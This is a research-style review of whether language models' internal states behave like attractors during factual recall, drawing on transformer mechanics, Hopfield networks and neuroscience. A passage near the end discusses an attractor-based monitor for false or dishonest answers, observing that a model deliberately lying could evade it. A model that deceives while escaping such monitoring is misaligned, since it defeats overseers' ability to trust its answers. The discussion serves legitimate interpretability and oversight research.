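# Do language models' internal states behave like attractors when they recall facts?

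## How a language model retrieves a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. It can produce many facts that are not in the text it receives. For example, most models continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", which must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this retrieval of stored facts "factual recall".

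Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe factual recall using dynamical systems, the mathematics of states that change step by step. They claim that when a model recalls a fact, its internal state moves toward an attractor, a state that nearby states approach, and that a large distance from any attractor indicates that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If so, some errors could be detected from the internal state before anyone checked the answer. These states are vectors at particular places in the network, so understanding the claim requires some idea of what those vectors are and what the network does to them.

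### From prompt to prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process each position in the text using only that position and the ones before it. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of France is" usually becomes five tokens. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, which is the starting value of the token's residual stream. The residual stream is a vector to which every layer adds its output, and its value at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta with 32 layers, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

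A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention, which consists of many heads working in parallel, is the only part that moves information between tokens. A head at "is" computes a relevance score for each of the five tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of vectors from those tokens to the vector at "is". The MLP processes each token separately.

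After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at "is" with a vector for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019) and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. This step uses only the final position, and "France" is one position earlier, so whatever the network has stored about France must reach "is" before the last layer.

Output entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the vocabulary. The entropy is about 0.24 bits if "Paris" has probability 0.97 and three other cities have 0.01 each, and 2 bits if four cities have 0.25 each. Low entropy does not prove that the answer is correct, because the entropy would also be about 0.24 bits if "Lyon" had the 0.97 instead of "Paris".

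### Three steps, and some complications

The best-known account of how "Paris" reaches the last position comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied two models that were already old at the time, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). It used about 1,200 queries per model from CounterFact, a standard collection of simple factual statements, and included only queries that the model got right. Each query pairs a subject (France) with a relation (capital of), and the model has to supply the attribute (Paris).

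In their account, early layers first enrich the representation of the subject's last token. For "France", they add many attributes associated with the country, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Attention then carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the one matching attribute from the enriched subject.

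Most of the evidence comes from disabling parts of the model and measuring the effect. When the team blocked the last token's attention to the subject across a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers, which is why the relation comes before the subject in the account. To measure enrichment, the team took the 50 vocabulary tokens that best fit the subject's hidden state and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Disabling a run of early MLPs reduced it by about 88%, while disabling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

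For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked what each update added to the final token. The eventual answer was the top token of at least one attention update in 68.2% of queries, and of at least one MLP update in 31.3%. The attention updates do more than copy the enriched subject state, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Matching vocabulary tokens to a half-processed hidden state is an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and it is least accurate in the early layers. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still call this account canonical, but note that the contributions of several mechanisms at different tokens add up.

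The enrichment step has proved hard to explain in detail. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The first two attention layers combine the tokens of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", at the position of the last one. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then produce a state from which a linear map can recover the sport, and later attention heads move the sport to the final token of the prompt. The team could not trace the lookup to specific neurons, or even to a single layer. They also argued that there is little reason to expect meaningful intermediate states while a network looks up a purely memorised fact.

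A newer test uses activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another run to see how the output changes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They first froze the subject by copying its hidden state at one layer into all later layers of the same run. On average, the earliest layer at which they could do this without losing the answer was 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen. The subject token's hidden state therefore contains what it needs for the fact by an early layer.

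Hochman and colleagues then swapped in states from a different subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel in a prompt about mother tongues, to find which layers the answer needed. It needed several layers but skipped at least one in 33.1% of LLaMA's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's. In about four cases out of five, the search also found a second set of layers, deeper and longer, that was enough to produce the answer. They conclude that the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic. They leave open whether the model uses the second set when its states are not altered.

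A fact may not be recoverable from a single hidden state. In one experiment, researchers kept the subject's "ready" state in all the later layers but replaced its states in the earlier layers with another subject's. LLaMA then missed the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%, so attention evidently also draws on the subject's states in earlier layers.

The relative importance of MLPs and attention also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They corrupted the subject with noise, then restored one component at a time. Restoring early MLPs did the most to recover the answer in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention did the most in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Blocking each component's output across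 five layers at a time gave broadly similar results.

In a third test, by contrast, corrupting the most important attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the effect by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the most important MLP layer. Choe and colleagues suggest that information takes other routes through attention when one is blocked, which is plausible. But LLaMA-3.2-3B also relied on early attention in the blocking test, one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results, and nobody knows what causes the differences. With 100 prompts per model, it seems safe to say that early attention matters much more in Qwen models than the GPT-2 account suggests, so findings about recall in one model family need checking in others.

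### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP adds a fact using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each row of the first matrix as a key and the matching row of the second as a value. The MLP multiplies the incoming hidden state by every key to get a match score, sets negative scores to zero, and adds up the values, each weighted by its score. The output is f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the hidden state, K is the keys, V is the values and f is the nonlinear function.

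A toy hidden state might have four slots, for France, Japan, capital and currency, so "capital of France" is (1, 0, 1, 0). The MLP stores three memories, and the last column gives their scores for a slightly disturbed input.

| Key | Value | Match with (1, 0, 1, 0) | Match with (0.9, 0.1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France + capital: (1, 0, 1, 0) | Paris | 2 | 1.9 |
| Japan + capital: (0, 1, 1, 0) | Tokyo | 1 | 1.1 |
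| France + currency: (1, 0, 0, 1) | euro | 1 | 0.9 |

For the clean input, the MLP adds two parts Paris, one part Tokyo and one part euro to the residual stream, so Paris gets the highest score in the final projection. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) uses nearly the same construction in its theory, with subject plus relation as the key and the answer as the value. That paper's construction squares the match scores, which turns 2 against 1 into 4 against 1.

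The lookup consists of one multiplication, setting negative numbers to zero, and another multiplication. No step repeats, and the state doesn't have to settle. With the disturbed input, the output contains a little less Paris and a little more Tokyo, and its error is about as large as the error in the input. The model still answers Paris, but only because its last step compares whole tokens. The MLP did not pull the state back the way an attractor would. A deep stack of layers in a real model might still do so, which would have to be tested by experiment, but recall itself does not require it.

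Real MLPs are more complicated than the toy example. The model Geva and colleagues studied in 2020 had 4,096 memories in each of its 16 layers, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of each layer's memories. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory in it. The layer's output is a blend of its memories, and later layers keep adjusting it.

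### How so many facts fit

Letting stored facts overlap is more efficient than giving each fact its own neuron. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) works out the benefit. The simplest memory in the paper is a d × d matrix, made by multiplying each fact's answer vector by its subject vector and adding up the results. Multiplying this matrix by one subject's vector gives the right answer's vector plus a little of every other answer's vector, depending on how much the subjects' vectors overlap.

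Exactly perpendicular vectors don't interfere, but only d of them fit into d dimensions, so the matrix holds d facts. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and far more of them fit. Most of the N stored facts then disturb a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, some upward and some downward, so the total disturbance grows like √N/d. It stays small compared with the right answer's score of about 1 until N approaches d². For d = 1,000, the matrix can hold roughly a million facts instead of a thousand, reduced by a logarithmic factor.

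The gain depends on requiring only that the right token get the highest score. A Hopfield network, the classic attractor memory, has to reproduce the stored pattern itself. Nichani and colleagues also show that an MLP with m hidden units can store roughly m × d facts. In a one-layer transformer, they find that either attention or the MLP can store the facts if it is large enough, which makes the differences between model families less surprising.

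Later work has brought such constructions closer to real transformers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built fact-storing MLPs by hand and showed that small transformers could use them for recall. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives an explicit formula for an MLP that stores on the order of W/log W facts in W parameters. A transformer can use such a memory only if the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a reasonable margin.

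Overlap also makes learning harder. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that must find the informative token in a sequence and map it to its label. For short sequences, it can reach the best possible capacity with about as few training examples as the task allows. For long ones, it needs more examples or more parameters, and the requirements multiply instead of adding up. Their proof covers only three steps of training, though longer runs showed similar scaling.

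Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose another theory, in which the subjects' embeddings store most of the information and the MLP stores very little. They consider N subjects with R relations each, such as birthplace and occupation. Because training shapes the embeddings, each one can hold all R answers as a sum of vectors, and the MLP only selects the answer for the relation in question. They prove that about 6R log N dimensions are enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. This doesn't save much storage in total, because every subject still needs its own embedding.

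Training finds this solution, at least in small models. A one-layer transformer memorised all the facts for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations in 128 dimensions, but needed 512 when the embeddings were frozen at random values. The researchers then froze the trained MLP, made up new facts and wrote the new answers into the subject embeddings. Without retraining, the MLP retrieved a substantial share of these answers, which a table of memorised pairs could not have done.

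For pretrained models, the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer from the subject's hidden state. On Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, the probe's first choice out of the whole vocabulary was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Popovič and Färber used the outputs of attention heads to predict the relation instead, and their probes picked the right one out of five with up to 91% accuracy. These results show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models correlational.

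Their theory also predicts how recall should fail. When they gave the small model too few dimensions, 84% to 89% of its errors were of the predicted kinds. Most were correct facts about the right subject that answered a different question, as when a model gives someone's birthplace instead of their occupation. They think these errors resemble hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers, whatever the cause, but they have not tested the link in pretrained models. Beckmann (2026) points out in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that the lookup mechanism will retrieve a stored association even if it is false.

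Researchers usually grade a detector of such errors by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random false answer as more likely to be wrong than a random true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Output entropy can also serve as a detector and takes almost no computation, so a method that needs access to hidden states should outperform it.

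## What an attractor is, and where one could exist in a language model

The toy MLP gave the right answer to a disturbed input, but it passed the disturbance on, whereas an attractor would remove it. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) argue that language models have an attractor for each fact they have memorised, meaning a region of hidden states that the model's computation pulls together, and none for facts they never learned. They call this description "exact, not a metaphor". That is a strong claim, because the mathematics of attractors rests on assumptions that a transformer does not obviously meet.

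### States, maps and basins

A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of numbers, and a rule for how the state changes. If the state changes in steps, the rule is a function f, called a map, that turns the current state x into the next state f(x). A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x.

The map f(x) = (3x − x³)/2 has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Applying it repeatedly to 0.2 gives 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943 and 0.995, approaching 1. Starting from −0.2, the values approach −1. The fixed points 1 and −1 are stable because nearby values move toward them, while 0 is unstable because any small deviation from it grows.

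The slope of f at a fixed point shows whether the point is stable, since each step multiplies a small deviation by roughly that slope. Here the slope is 1.5 at 0, so small deviations grow, and zero at 1 and −1, so they shrink. For a state with many numbers, the Jacobian replaces the slope. It is a table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives the standard condition for stability, which is that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian must be smaller than 1 in size. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the map stretches a deviation along one of certain special directions.

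The basin of attraction of 1 is the set of all starting states that end there. In this example, 0 is the boundary between the basins of 1 and −1. Two starting states on opposite sides of 0 can be arbitrarily close together and still end up 2 apart.

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set may be a point, a line, a curved surface of any dimension (called a manifold), or a cycle that the state repeats forever. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist, also co-wrote the paper on language models.

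These types differ in which disturbances they remove. A point attractor removes every small disturbance. A line attractor removes the part that pushes the state off the line but keeps the part along it, so it can store a continuous quantity. If the attractor is a K-dimensional manifold in an N-dimensional state space, about √(K/N) of the size of a random disturbance survives. For a line in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 1/64.

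The word "eventually" in the definition matters because a state can move a little closer to a point for a few steps and then turn away. Those few steps are not enough evidence that the point attracts the state.

### A memory that repairs its input

The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns as point attractors. Its state is a list of units, each 1 or −1. In the form given in *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the rows of a matrix X are the stored patterns, the weights are W = XᵀX, and each update replaces the state q with sign(Wq). The update multiplies q by each pattern position by position and adds up the products to get their overlap. It then sums the patterns, weighted by their overlaps, and keeps only the sign of each entry.

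Suppose the network stores A = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). This version keeps each unit's connection to itself, though some versions delete it.

| Starting state | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Weighted sum | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | (8, 4, 8, −8, −4, −8) | A |
| A with bit 1 flipped | 4 | 0 | (4, 4, 4, −4, −4, −4) | A |
| A with bit 2 flipped | 4 | 4 | (8, 0, 8, −8, 0, −8) | undecided in bits 2 and 5 |

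The network fully repairs the flipped first bit, and a second update changes nothing. It cannot repair a flipped second bit, because A and B differ only in bits 2 and 5, so the flip leaves the state equally close to both memories. If a unit with zero input keeps its old value, this state does not change. It is a fixed point but not an attractor, because correcting bit 2 moves the network to A, changing bit 5 moves it to B, and the network never returns from either.

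The basins in this network are small. Only five of the 64 possible states end at A: A itself and the four states you get by flipping one of the bits A shares with B. The network also has two attractors that nobody stored, A and B with all their signs reversed, so even in this textbook case a stable state is not always a memory.

Unlike the toy MLP's output, the Hopfield network's output after the first flip contains no trace of the error. Khona and Fiete note that a feedforward computation of a few steps can also correct errors. For example, adding a threshold after a lookup would do it. Error correction therefore doesn't prove that a network has an attractor. A network does need recurrent dynamics for its state to persist once the input has gone.

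### Attention as one Hopfield update

Transformers have a direct mathematical connection to Hopfield networks. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version whose states can be any real numbers. With the stored patterns as the columns of X, its update is

new state = X · softmax(β Xᵀ · state)

The network scores every stored pattern by its similarity to the state, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and replaces the state with the weighted average of the patterns. The number β sets how strongly the best match dominates the average. An attention head does the same computation, with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns, and then multiplies by one more matrix to produce the values.

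One update is not the same as convergence, as a network with just two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), makes clear. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), the first number of the state changes as follows:

| | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 8 | 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| β = 1 | 0.8 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.5 |

With β = 8, a single update nearly completes the retrieval. With β = 1, the state after one update still favours the first pattern, but further updates would take it to an even mixture of the two. Anyone who saw only the first update could easily mistake this for a weaker version of the retrieval at β = 8.

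Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy of the state converges if the updates continue, and that one update gets exponentially close to a fixed point if the stored pattern is well separated from the others. They needed the second result because each layer of a deep network runs only once. When patterns are similar, the network can settle on an average of several. They found that attention heads in trained transformers mostly compute such averages, over all tokens in the first layers and over some of them in higher layers.

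A transformer does not repeat the update either. It adds the result to the residual stream instead of replacing the state, and the next layer compares different queries with different keys. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the match is exact only for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity, so they leave their inputs unchanged.

A more basic problem for factual recall is that the patterns attention compares are vectors at the tokens of the prompt. "The capital of France is" has five tokens, and none of them is "Paris". The equivalence is correct, but it describes a memory for the context, so an attractor for a fact stored in the weights would have to come from somewhere else.

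### Across the layers

A language model repeats its computation in two ways. Depth dynamics are the changes in a hidden state from layer to layer within one forward pass. Generation dynamics are the changes from one generated token to the next. Anyone who claims that a model has attractors has to specify which dynamics they mean.

Liang and colleagues apply the idea of an attractor to depth, at least in their formal argument. Each layer takes a hidden state h to h + Δ(h), and they treat the whole stack as an iterated system whose fixed points are the memorised facts. But every layer has its own weights, so Δ is a different function each time. If layer 10 adds nothing to a state, that state is a fixed point of layer 10, but layer 11 will usually change it. The stack also ends after a few dozen layers, so there is no long run over which the state could converge to anything. Farid also concludes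 that notions such as attractors need finite-time versions when applied to depth.

Because of attention, the update at "is" also depends on the hidden states at the other four tokens. Strictly, then, the system's state consists of the hidden states at all five tokens, and we can define a map for one token only if we hold the other hidden states constant.

Despite these objections, layers can still bring different states closer together. Suppose that odd-numbered layers apply x → (x + 1)/2 and even-numbered layers apply x → (x − 1)/2. The odd layers pull toward 1 and the even ones toward −1, so no state is fixed for both, and the values never settle. Yet each layer halves the distance between any two states. Starting values of 0 and 0.8 become 0.5 and 0.9, then −0.25 and −0.05. This shrinking is called contraction, and it is well defined for any number of layers, whether or not the layers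 are alike.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, build their theory on a related idea. They give each layer its own reference state μ and call a layer radially contractive if it brings states closer to the next layer's reference:

distance from f(h) to the next μ ≤ α × distance from h to the current μ, with α < 1

If α were 0.9 in each of 20 consecutive layers, only about 12% of the original distance would remain. A state entering such a region has been proved to stay trapped for as long as the layers contract. The proof assumes the contraction, so whether real layers contract has to be measured, for instance with Lyapunov exponents, which give the average rate at which nearby states separate or converge.

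Cherukuri and Varshney's basins also differ greatly from those of Liang and colleagues. Cherukuri and Varshney compute each reference state by averaging over prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello". In their account, a state near the reference has lost the details of the question, and the model hallucinates because it is inside the basin. For Liang and colleagues, the model hallucinates because it is outside every basin. Both accounts could be true of different regions, but being close to a basin centre is a sign of hallucination in the first account and a sign against it in the second.

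### From token to token

Generation looks more like the textbook case because the model applies the same weights at every step and receives its own output as input. But the state is the entire context, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier value. Farid points out that statements about loops in generated text are really about the most recent tokens. Random sampling can also divert the text.

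Even so, repetition loops are a convincing example of attractor-like behaviour. A model that has written the same phrase several times becomes more likely to write it again. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that the chance of leaving a loop depends on the gap between the repeated token's score and the best alternative's score, divided by the sampling temperature. The temperature controls how random the choice of token is. With a gap of 5, the odds of choosing the alternative are about 1 in 150 at temperature 1 and 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. As the model repeated the phrase, the gap grew and then levelled off.

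The same thing happens at larger scales. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) documents reasoning models that get stuck repeating statements while their hidden states cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that repeatedly paraphrased their own output settled into stable cycles instead of producing ever more varied text.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) removes both obstacles, the growing context and the random sampling. Instead of choosing a token, Jones fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and kept the prompt and the position of this one input constant. The same map can then be applied to its own output indefinitely. Jones proved that for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct this map has attracting cycles, including one of eight steps. At another setting, cycles of two and three steps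 coexist, each with its own basin. Other settings produced chaos, in which tiny differences grow.

Trained transformers can therefore have attractors in the full mathematical sense. But the attractors Jones found are loops of text, and he says that ordinary generation, where the context keeps growing, is a different system.

Recalling a fact usually takes too few generation steps for the dynamics over those steps to converge. If "Paris" is one token, the model produces it in a single forward pass, so all of the recall happens across its layers. Liang and colleagues trained their model on five-digit codes, which take several steps to write, and they discuss convergence over both layers and generation steps. Evidence about one kind of convergence does not necessarily apply to the other.

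Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, makes a claim only about generation. He sampled many answers to the same prompt and compared the true ones with the false ones. Because the prompt was the same, the model's predictions were identical before the first token, and in most cases they diverged right after it. He attributes the split to two basins. However, a wrong first token stays in the context and influences everything after it, so an error could persist without any force drawing the hidden state back.

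### Models that loop by design

Some newer transformers apply the same block of layers many times before predicting a token, so the objection that layers differ largely doesn't apply to them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models and measured how far each hidden state was from its value after 128 loops. The hidden states of Huginn-0125, Parcae and a converted Llama model converged quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting. In the models that converged, each layer of the block had its own stable state, so the hidden state eventually repeated the same cycle on every loop.

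Stability depended on supplying the original input again at each loop. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, every configuration without this was unstable. One of them still appeared to converge when the team compared only the directions of the hidden states, because the vectors had grown so long that each new addition barely changed their direction. Ordinary transformers also keep adding to a residual stream, so a measure that ignores length could be misleading there too.

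*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, ICML 2026) went further and built fixed points into the model's design. In its "Attractor Models", an ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector. A smaller network then refines it repeatedly, receiving the original proposal each time, until the vector almost stops changing. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps, compared with 12.4% when the smaller network received the proposal only at the start.

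These attractors have little to do with memory for particular facts. A Hopfield network has one map with many attractors, and the input sets the starting state. In an Attractor Model, the input changes the map, so each input can have its own fixed point whether or not the model can answer correctly. The small version had a perplexity of 34 on held-out text, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Almost all of its states still converged. Convergence in this model indicates that the computation has finished, but it is weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

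Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also found that training moved the initial proposal close to the fixed point, so they could remove the refinement step afterwards with little loss. A feedforward network can evidently learn to produce a state near an equilibrium directly. Finding a hidden state near the centre of a supposed basin in an ordinary model therefore would not show that the layers had pulled it there.

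### Clusters, plateaus and several right answers

Token clustering is easily confused with attraction to a fact. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet studied an idealised transformer in which attention pulls the tokens of a prompt toward one another. They proved that the tokens gather into clusters, which can be metastable, meaning that they last a long time before merging into a single point.

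In 2026, *Part 1* of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong tested this theory in seven trained models from the GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT families. Tokens clustered in every trained model on every real prompt, and the clusters often persisted over several layers. Tokens did not cluster in an untrained ALBERT. In the idealised model, the energy should always rise, but it fell at some point in every trained model, so the mechanism behind their clustering must be different.

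Farid's results for GPT-2 suggest the opposite. With random weights, the average alignment of the tokens rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, where 1 means that all tokens point in the same direction. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The two tests used different measures, and the untrained models had different architectures, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to say in general that training causes clustering.

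Clustering concerns different tokens within one prompt, while the attractor claim concerns reaching the same fact from different starting states, such as those at the last tokens of "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is". Those two could arrive at the same state without any clustering within either prompt. If the states of all the tokens in a prompt merged into one point, the model would lose information it needs.

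An activation plateau is a range of disturbances that leave later activations or the output almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence of an attractor than it may seem, since even the toy MLP has a plateau but no attractor. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026), which studies models that restore corrupted text, similarly warns that a model may recover the missing tokens of an unfamiliar sentence by predicting them correctly from the remaining words, without a basin around the sentence.

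The attractor picture is harder to apply to questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a French city. Cherukuri and Varshney expect the geometry to depend on the number of valid answers, with a point attractor for a single answer and a manifold for open-ended tasks such as summarising. They expect several competing basins for questions that invite common misconceptions.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the cases where all three answers were correct. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including those already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention and the MLPs lowered the scores of the answers already listed. Yan and Jia found this by matching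 the outputs of individual components with vocabulary tokens, and supported it with experiments that disabled or restored parts of the computation.

It is unclear what the attractor would be in this case. If each city had its own, the state should settle on one of them, but the middle layers promote several at once. A Hopfield network that did this would be stuck in a mixture of memories, which normally counts as a failure of retrieval, whereas the language model is working correctly. The later layers then push the state away from "Paris", an answer the model has just recalled. One could instead assign an attractor to the whole question, including the answers so far. That would fit the results, but then almost any change to the prompt would create a new attractor, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

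A single correct answer is a fairer place to start, with contraction over the layers as the property to look for. Even then, an attractor-based monitor for false or dishonest answers depends on a series of claims that could fail separately:

1. **Known facts converge.** When a model recalls a fact, the later layers bring nearby hidden states together, including states from different wordings of the question and states that researchers have deliberately disturbed.
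2. **Each fact has its own state.** The states for France's capital gather in one place and those for Japan's capital in another. If everything converged to the same region, contraction would carry no information about which fact the model had recalled.
3. **False answers do not converge in this way.** When the model lacks the fact, its hidden state stays far from every basin centre, the average state over several wordings of a question about one fact. A false belief that the model has memorised would be an awkward exception, since it could have a basin as well.
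4. **The distance adds to ordinary probes.** A probe trained on the same hidden states may already detect most errors. The distance to the nearest centre, called the margin, is worth computing only if it catches errors that such a probe and output entropy miss, or if it keeps working on kinds of questions where they fail.
5. **The signal also reveals lying.** Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it internally represents as true. A model that knows the capital of France and deliberately answers "Lyon" may recall "Paris" perfectly well, so its hidden state could converge just as it does before an honest answer.

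## How neuroscientists test for attractors

Neuroscientists have tested brain circuits for attractors for decades. Their main difficulty is that stable activity can look identical in recordings whether the circuit's own connections stabilise it or its input keeps pushing it to the same place. The same difficulty arises in language models.

In their 2022 review, Khona and Fiete list the properties an attractor network should have. Its activity should stay near a small set of its possible states and return there quickly after a disturbance. The set should also be invariant, meaning that the same states appear at different times, in different surroundings, in waking and sleep, and after any input favouring one of them is removed. If the circuit adds up a signal over time, equal changes in the signal should move the state by equal distances. The wiring may also show a matching structure, which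 they consider supporting evidence, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

Khona and Fiete consider invariance essential because simpler mechanisms can also produce a small set of states and a quick return to them after a disturbance. If an animal does only a few things, its brain receives only a few kinds of input, so neural activity will take few forms whatever the circuit is like. A circuit that merely copies a simple signal from elsewhere will also recover from any disturbance as soon as the signal overwrites it.

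### How steady input can mimic an attractor

Suppose a state x moves halfway toward an input u at every step, so the next state is (x + u)/2. With u = 1, a state that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, approaching 1. With u = −1, it moves from 0.2 to −0.4, −0.7 and −0.85, approaching −1. If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 0.6 while u = 1, it returns to 0.8 and then 0.9. An observer who didn't know about u would see two stable states and recovery from disturbances.

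Without the input, the first system's state halves at each step, so it falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and it also shrinks toward zero from −1. Under the map (3x − x³)/2, a state at 1 or −1 stays there without any input. Technically, 1 is an attractor of the first system while u stays at 1, but the input sets that value and the system itself stores nothing.

Neuroscientists can test for an attractor by removing the input and checking whether the activity persists. According to Khona and Fiete, activity in the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position persists in the dark, where no image can correct it. Drugs that weaken the connections between the circuit's neurons make the activity fade faster.

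Another test is to keep the input fixed and change the state. With the input fixed at u = 1, every starting value ends at 1, whereas under (3x − x³)/2 the starting values 0.2 and −0.2 end at different values. This test is more useful for transformers because they always have a prompt.

### Two endpoints in the frontal cortex

One of the clearest results comes from the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area of the mouse brain that helps plan movements. Mice learned to respond to a cue with one of two movements after waiting about a second. During the wait, activity in this area moved toward one of two endpoints, one for each movement direction. Researchers then used light to briefly silence the area.

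According to Khona and Fiete, the activity sometimes recovered and continued to the endpoint it had been approaching. At other times it jumped to the opposite endpoint, and the mouse made the wrong movement. The endpoints were also similar when the cue came through a different sense, which is a partial test of invariance.

The errors are more informative than the recoveries because an outside signal that still carried the cue should have brought the activity back to the correct endpoint, but the activity settled at the wrong one. The disturbance might also have changed that signal, so the experiment doesn't prove that this area alone generates the dynamics. Khona and Fiete treat where an attractor is as a separate question from whether it exists.

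### Abrupt and gradual changes in the hippocampus

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that fire when an animal is in a particular location. When the animal's surroundings change enough, many place cells change their firing at once. According to *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping*, a network with separate attractors should resist small changes in its input but respond as a group to large ones.

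*Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* describes a 2005 experiment that tested for attractors in rats. The rats first explored a square box and a circular one that also differed in colour and texture. After three days, the researchers used a single adjustable box for both shapes. Four of the six rats had distinct patterns of hippocampal activity for the square and the circle. Those four then explored a series of octagons ranging from nearly square to nearly circular.

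Of the 33 cells recorded, 28 switched abruptly from the square pattern to the circle pattern. In one rat, 17 cells distinguished the two shapes, and almost all of them switched between the same two octagons. The series had five steps from square to circle, so if each cell had switched at a random step, independently of the others, the chance of all 17 switching at the same step would have been 0.2 to the power of 16, or about 1 in 150 billion.

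The cells could also have changed together because they shared an input that switched abruptly. But in two rats the switching point moved between the first and second series of octagons, so the same shape produced the square pattern one time and the circle pattern another. That is hard to explain by shape alone, though the rats may have learned something between the two series. The activity also settled somewhat in the more square-like octagons, becoming more square-like over about two minutes.

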